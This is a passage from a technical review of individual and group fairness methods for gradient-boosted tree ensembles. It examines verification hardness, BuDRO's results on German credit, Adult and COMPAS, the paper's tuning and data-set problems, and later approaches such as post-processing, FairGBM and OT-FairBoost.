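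They prove that testing an ensemble for sensitivity is NP-hard, even when only one feature can change and the trees have depth 3. The proof turns a logical formula into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each tree outputs a small positive number if its clause is satisfied and −1 if it is not, so the total is positive only if every clause is satisfied. One more tree is added so that a positive total also requires an extra variable to be true. Changing that variable can change the class exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast test for sensitivity would therefore also solve a hard logic problem, deciding whether such a formula has a solution.

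Solvers can still handle many practical models. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness result to trees of depth 1, but its solver handles some ensembles far larger than one would expect from that result. The solver searches for examples close to the data, because earlier methods often returned pairs of inputs unlike any real person.

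A single violating pair does not show how common violations are. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, compute upper and lower bounds on the share of the input space that a model treats fairly, and the bounds tighten as the program runs. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, instead estimate how many regions contain violations, with a chosen margin of error and level of confidence.

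| Work | Result | Reported scale and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | One violating pair, or proof that none exists | NP-hard at depth 3 |
| Varshney and colleagues | A violating pair close to the data | Up to 800 trees of depth 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of the input space treated fairly | 50 trees of depth 3; 131 seconds on average, all 25 tests completed |
| Naik and colleagues | Approximate number of sensitive regions | 10–100 trees of depth 3–6; 1,552 of 3,194 tests completed within 30 minutes |

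These methods can establish fairness where the performance gap cannot, but usually under a narrower definition of similarity. They change the protected feature and either hold the others fixed or let them vary within a set tolerance. Zhao and colleagues allow no tolerance on categorical features. When gender is the protected feature, a husband and a wife with otherwise identical records don't count as similar because "husband" and "wife" are different categories, but the fair metric can place them close together.

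Their percentages also describe possible inputs rather than people. On German credit, Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinary XGBoost model treated 99.96% of the input space fairly with respect to age, but they could still draw almost a million inputs that violated fairness from the remaining 0.04% in about half a minute. The percentages don't measure how many real applicants resemble those inputs. The performance gap is a better guide to that because it weights every person in the training data equally.

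BuDRO's smaller models look feasible to verify. The COMPAS model has 68 trees of depth 2, and the German credit model has 90 trees of depth 4. Both are smaller than the largest ensembles Naik and colleagues tested, which had 100 trees of depth 6, although their method completed fewer than half of the tests with more than 400 distinct thresholds. The Adult model has a depth of 14, much deeper than any in the table. Zhao and colleagues warn that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

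## Results on credit, income and recidivism data, and later fair boosting methods

Vargo and colleagues tested BuDRO on three data sets that fairness researchers often use. On all three, changing a protected or related attribute altered fewer of BuDRO's decisions than plain XGBoost's in at least one test. The gains were clearest when only a gender or race entry changed, and weaker when a feature correlated with the protected attribute changed. On two of the data sets, BuDRO was two to three points less accurate than XGBoost.

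### Design and measures

The German credit data set contains 1,000 loan applicants, and the task is to classify them as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected attribute. Adult (predicting income above $50,000) and COMPAS (predicting reoffending within two years) both have gender and race as protected attributes. Vargo and colleagues averaged test results over ten random splits of each data set into 80% training and 20% test data. They used balanced accuracy for German credit and Adult, where the rarer class makes up only 30% of people in the first and about 25% in the second.

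They compared BuDRO with six other methods:

- Plain XGBoost.
- Projection, which removes the sensitive subspace from the data and then trains plain XGBoost on what remains.
- Reweighing, which weights the training people so that group membership is statistically independent of the label, and then trains XGBoost. It needs a finite number of groups, so they did not use it with age.
- A neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.
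- SenSR, also with a neural network.
- Adversarial debiasing, which trains a neural network so that a second model cannot predict the protected attribute from its outputs.

SenSR and adversarial debiasing appear only for Adult and COMPAS. The Adult figures for all three neural methods come from the SenSR paper.

To compute consistency, Vargo and colleagues make one copy of the test data for each value of an attribute and assign that value to everyone in the copy. Consistency is the share of people whose predicted class is the same in every copy. On German credit, they vary a "personal status" feature that combines sex and marital status. On Adult, they compute spouse consistency by labeling everyone a husband and then a wife, and gender-and-race consistency from the four combinations of gender and race. On COMPAS, they vary gender and race separately.

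The paper also reports group gaps. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of high-earning men and 70% of high-earning women, and 90% of low-earning men and 94% of low-earning women. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.04, so GAP_Max, the larger gap, is 0.10 and GAP_RMS, their root mean square, is 0.076.

### Results

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten splits.

| Data set and measure | BuDRO | Plain XGBoost | Projection |
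|---|---|---|---|
| **German credit:** balanced accuracy | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.723 ± 0.019 | 0.698 ± 0.024 |
| Status consistency | 0.974 ± 0.025 | 0.920 ± 0.022 | 0.960 ± 0.029 |
| Age GAP_RMS | 0.151 ± 0.048 | 0.241 ± 0.109 | 0.144 ± 0.064 |
| **Adult:** balanced accuracy | 0.815 ± 0.005 | 0.844 ± 0.003 | 0.787 ± 0.005 |
| Spouse consistency | 0.944 ± 0.013 | 0.942 ± 0.007 | 0.881 ± 0.079 |
| Gender-and-race consistency | 0.957 ± 0.007 | 0.913 ± 0.008 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
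| Gender GAP_RMS | 0.114 ± 0.013 | 0.166 ± 0.008 | 0.069 ± 0.018 |
| Race GAP_RMS | 0.072 ± 0.017 | 0.082 ± 0.013 | 0.050 ± 0.016 |
| **COMPAS:** accuracy | 0.652 ± 0.012 | 0.677 ± 0.014 | 0.671 ± 0.012 |
| Gender consistency | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.944 ± 0.038 | 0.873 ± 0.025 |
| Race consistency | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.981 ± 0.040 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Gender GAP_RMS | 0.099 ± 0.037 | 0.180 ± 0.041 | 0.150 ± 0.030 |
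| Race GAP_RMS | 0.125 ± 0.021 | 0.215 ± 0.046 | 0.185 ± 0.033 |

The COMPAS gaps are from the paper's appendix because the main text swaps the two gap columns. As printed there, the largest gap is smaller than the root mean square, which is impossible.

Vargo and colleagues say in their introduction and closing summary that BuDRO preserves the accuracy of gradient boosting. This holds on German credit, where the difference is well within the variation between splits. But BuDRO loses 2.9 points on Adult, many times the standard deviation, and 2.5 points on COMPAS.

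On German credit, changing the status feature alters BuDRO's decision for about 5 of the 200 test people and plain XGBoost's for about 16. With projection, the number is about 8, too close to BuDRO's to separate the two methods. On Adult, changing gender and race alters 4.3% of BuDRO's decisions, half the rate for plain XGBoost. But spouse consistency is practically the same for BuDRO and plain XGBoost, while the neural network scored only 0.848. BuDRO's advantage over the network on this measure therefore comes from boosted trees in general rather than from fairness training.

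On Adult, SenSR has a balanced accuracy of 0.789, lower than BuDRO's, but only 1.6% of its decisions change when gender and race change, and its gender GAP_RMS is 0.068. On COMPAS, the two methods are equally accurate, and BuDRO does slightly better on every fairness measure.

A model can do well on group fairness and still treat similar individuals differently. On COMPAS, reweighing has the smallest race GAP_RMS, 0.069, but changing the race entry changes its prediction for almost one in five defendants.

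### Why projection passes one test and does badly on another

On Adult, projection is certain to score 1 on gender-and-race consistency. It removes both columns, so changing them cannot affect the model.

Projection removes only part of the change from "husband" to "wife", the part that lies along the learned gender direction. If that direction has weight 0.5 on "wife" and −0.5 on "husband", the change raises the "wife" column by 0.5 after projection instead of 1. A linear model with the same weights would respond less to the change, but a tree can separate husbands from wives as easily as before, because it only needs a threshold between the two values. Without the gender column, the trees may even rely more on the relationship columns, which would explain why projection scored below plain XGBoost. Projection's score also varied widely between splits.

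The COMPAS result for projection looks wrong. Gender is one of the directions that projection should remove, so gender consistency should be exactly 1, but the reported figure is 0.873. Either this version of projection left in some gender information or the test changed something besides gender. BuDRO's higher score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that it treats genders more consistently than projection does.

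### Unequal tuning

Vargo and colleagues tuned some methods more thoroughly than others. On German credit, they ran a grid search over ten splits for plain XGBoost and projection but tuned BuDRO by hand on one split, which should favor the two baselines on accuracy. They always ran reweighing with XGBoost's default settings, which probably explains part of its low balanced accuracy on Adult (0.784).

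On Adult, the imbalance in tuning favors BuDRO. Vargo et al. ran a grid of BuDRO settings on ten splits and plotted fairness against accuracy on the test data. They then looked for patterns among the settings with balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.825 and high spouse consistency. For plain XGBoost and projection, they chose the settings with the best test accuracy on one split, without regard to fairness.

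The final results come from ten new splits of the same people. With random splits, about 89% of the people in a new test set would have been in at least one earlier test set. Vargo and colleagues reply that it would be "willfully ignorant" to disregard what they had learned, and that a user could plausibly find similar settings by hand. With about 9,000 people in each test set, the overlap probably has little effect on accuracy. The larger problem is that they compared a model chosen partly for fairness with one chosen only for accuracy.

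Vargo et al. partly address this with accuracy–fairness curves for Adult. They grouped each method's results into narrow bands of balanced accuracy and kept the settings with the smallest gender GAP_RMS in each band. No settings reduced plain XGBoost's gender gap. Projection had small gaps but could not reach high accuracy. At the same accuracy, BuDRO matched projection's gaps and had better spouse consistency. Reweighing had high accuracy and small gaps, but its spouse consistency was always poor. In a separate set of curves for BuDRO, spouse consistency never fell below 94%.

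These curves make it unlikely that tuning alone explains BuDRO's smaller gender gap on Adult. However, the best settings were chosen on test data, which favors methods with more settings to try, and the other two data sets have no such curves. Vargo and colleagues also do not report a control using plain XGBoost with BuDRO's tree depth, learning rate and number of trees, so it is unclear how much of the gain in consistency comes from the adversary and how much from more conservative settings.

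### The COMPAS model barely moves

That control matters most on COMPAS. BuDRO's model there has 68 trees of depth 2 and a learning rate of 0.000015. Its learning rate times its number of trees is about 0.001, compared with 0.8 for plain XGBoost.

These settings suggest that every predicted probability is within about 0.0005 of one half. XGBoost by default starts everyone at a probability of one half, where a tree can change the log-odds by at most about 2 before the learning rate shrinks the step. After 68 trees, the log-odds can have moved by at most 68 × 0.000015 × 2 ≈ 0.002. The model can still classify people, because the class depends only on which side of one half they fall. Its group gaps are not zero, as they would be if it put everyone in one class.

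But the adversary then has almost no differences in loss to exploit, because everybody's loss is close to 0.693 and no two losses differ by more than about 0.002. Unless the smoothing parameter γ of the entropy-regularized solver was also tiny, the losses hardly affected how the solver shared each person's label among similar people, and it did so in nearly the same way every round. The 68 trees would then be nearly identical, and the finished classifier would amount to a single tree with at most four groups.

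Such a tree has at most three splits and can easily avoid using gender and race. Perfect consistency would then be unsurprising, and it would come more from averaging labels over similar people than from searching for unfair treatment. The predicted probabilities would also be useless as estimates of risk, even where the predicted classes are right.

### What the consistency tests measure

Vargo and colleagues wanted a measure independent of the fair metric, but three of their five tests (gender and race on Adult, gender on COMPAS, and race on COMPAS) change only entries that the metric ignores. Any model trained without those columns would score 1 on all three. The researchers kept the columns in Adult to see how fair the method could make a model that was able to use gender and race. The result therefore shows that the training works, but it isn't evidence that a lender should prefer BuDRO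 to deleting two columns.

The status and spouse tests are more informative because they change features that can stand in for a protected attribute. BuDRO beats plain XGBoost on the status test and ties with it on the spouse test.

All five tests also depend on whether the altered record describes an equivalent person. In a footnote, Vargo and colleagues call this "somewhat debatable" and ask whether changing only gender gives an equivalent individual of another gender. The same problem led Ehyaei and colleagues to use causal models. It is more serious in the spouse test, which labels unmarried people as husbands and wives without changing their gender entries. Many of the resulting records, such as a male wife in 1994 census data, resemble nobody in the training set, so a model's behavior on them may reveal little about how it treats real couples.

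### Problems with the data sets

The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the German credit data, warns of "severe errors in the coding information" in the widely used version. Ulrike Grömping published a correction, *South German Credit Data*, in 2019, two years before the BuDRO paper appeared. One error reversed the code for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers seemed to be German. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns that many fairness researchers still extract sex from the combined status variable years after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), for example, splits the variable into sex and marital status.

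Vargo and colleagues used the older version, including its labels for personal status, a feature they picked because some of its categories correlate with age. In their regression, "male, divorced or separated" is associated with being older, and "male, married or widowed" with being younger. The second association would be strange if the label were right, so it may result from the coding errors.

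The comparison between methods remains valid despite the errors, because XGBoost uses only the codes, not their meanings, and BuDRO's decisions do change less when the code changes. The errors do cast doubt on describing the test as changing someone's sex or marital status. The age gaps don't depend on the status labels. However, the loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample deliberately contains a far higher proportion of bad risks than the bank had, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to lending today.

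The Adult dataset dates from 1994 and has about 50,000 rows, while ACSIncome, a modern replacement, uses 2018 survey data and has 1.6 million. With an 80% training split of ACSIncome, BuDRO's basic version would need a distance matrix with about 1.6 trillion entries, so testing on ACSIncome would show whether BuDRO's shortcuts scale. The COMPAS labels are a problem because recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest. If policing differs by race, a method that takes the labels as given can learn that difference, and checking whether predictions stay the same when the race entry changes would not reveal it.

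### Running time

| Data set | Plain XGBoost, seconds per tree | BuDRO, seconds per tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.0065 | 0.21 | 32 |
| COMPAS | 0.0175 | 0.77 | 44 |
| Adult | 0.20 | 7.3 | 36 |

Each figure is the total training time that Vargo and colleagues report, divided by the number of boosting steps. Plain XGBoost ran on four processors for every data set, while BuDRO ran on two for the smaller data sets and on four plus a graphics card for Adult. The Adult ratio therefore probably understates the difference in training time on equal hardware.

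BuDRO's final models used fewer trees, which narrows the difference in total time. At these rates, BuDRO's 180-tree Adult model takes about 22 minutes to train, and the 816-tree plain model takes just under 3. Twenty-two minutes is manageable for a single model but adds up quickly in a search over hundreds of settings.

### Smoothing the outputs afterwards

Later researchers proposed other fairness methods that also work with boosted trees. Three of the main proposals are post-processing, limits on group error rates, and a penalty on differences between groups. None of the three includes an experimental comparison with BuDRO.

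Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, leave the trained model alone and adjust its outputs. The team includes Sun as well as Yurochkin. They connect similar people in a graph, where the link W_ij between two people is e^(−θd²) if their fair distance d is below a threshold and zero otherwise, with θ setting how fast the link weakens. Given the model's outputs ŷ, they choose new outputs f that minimize

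Σ_i (f_i − ŷ_i)² + (λ/2) Σ_ij W_ij (f_i − f_j)²

The first term keeps the new outputs close to the old ones, and the second penalizes differences between the outputs for similar people. Applicants A and B from the earlier example are at fair distance zero but have predicted repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. With λ = 1 and no other links, the adjusted values are 0.73 and 0.57, and a larger λ brings them closer together.

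Petersen and colleagues' method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on trees without gradients or retraining. It compares people's outputs with each other and ignores the labels, which avoids the tie between fairness and accuracy in SenSR and BuDRO. But an applicant's score then depends on who else is in the graph. For a new applicant, the method holds everyone else's score fixed and takes a weighted average of the applicant's original score and those of similar people. The theorem about local fairness assumes a smooth model, so it doesn't cover trees, even though the algorithm works on them.

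On a task of predicting occupations from biographies, post-processing raised the share of predictions that stayed the same after swapping names and gender pronouns from 0.942 to 0.986, but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.846 to 0.830. SenSeI reached 0.977 with a balanced accuracy of 0.843. On detecting toxic comments, post-processing beat SenSeI on both measures. Applying post-processing to plain XGBoost on Adult would need little computation and would directly test whether BuDRO's more demanding training is worthwhile.

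### Boosting with group constraints

*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) trains boosted trees under limits on how much error rates can differ between groups. For example, a lender might require that the model wrongly reject creditworthy women no more often than creditworthy men. Because error rates change in jumps, FairGBM fits each new tree using a smooth substitute for them. Each constraint also has a multiplier, which rises when the actual error rates violate the constraint. For missed positives, the substitute has the same gradient as the log loss, so FairGBM in effect adds weight to creditworthy members of the group that the model serves worst and takes some away from creditworthy members of the other groups. BuDRO also shifts weight toward people on whom the model does badly, but it sets the weights person by person, using similarity between individuals.

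On ACSIncome, FairGBM scored 99.3% on equality of missed positives between men and women (100% means equal rates), compared with 74.6% for plain LightGBM. Accuracy was about the same, and training took 2.1 times as long, a much smaller slowdown than BuDRO's. Cruz and colleagues also tested FairGBM on bank-account fraud, allowing at most 5% of legitimate customers to be blocked. They name BuDRO as the related method for individual fairness and say that FairGBM cannot handle individual-fairness measures.

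*OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) penalizes differences between the groups' whole distributions of scores. Like BuDRO, it uses optimal transport, but it matches model outputs instead of people's features. A woman who scores higher than 70% of women is matched with the score that exceeds 70% of men's, and the penalty pulls the two scores together. The matched people may share only their rank within their group, so the method can equalize groups while treating similar individuals differently. Ties put kinks in the penalty, as they do in BuDRO's loss, so Shilova and colleagues use a one-sided slope and show that the two possible slopes converge as the data grow.

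On income data from Tennessee, their method cut the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 18.5 percentage points to 1.4. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks people, fell from 0.885 to 0.875. When the target was equal error rates, the method left a gap of 3.1 points, compared with 9.2 for FairGBM. Training took about 20 times as long as with plain LightGBM on a data set of more than a million job advertisements shown to users.
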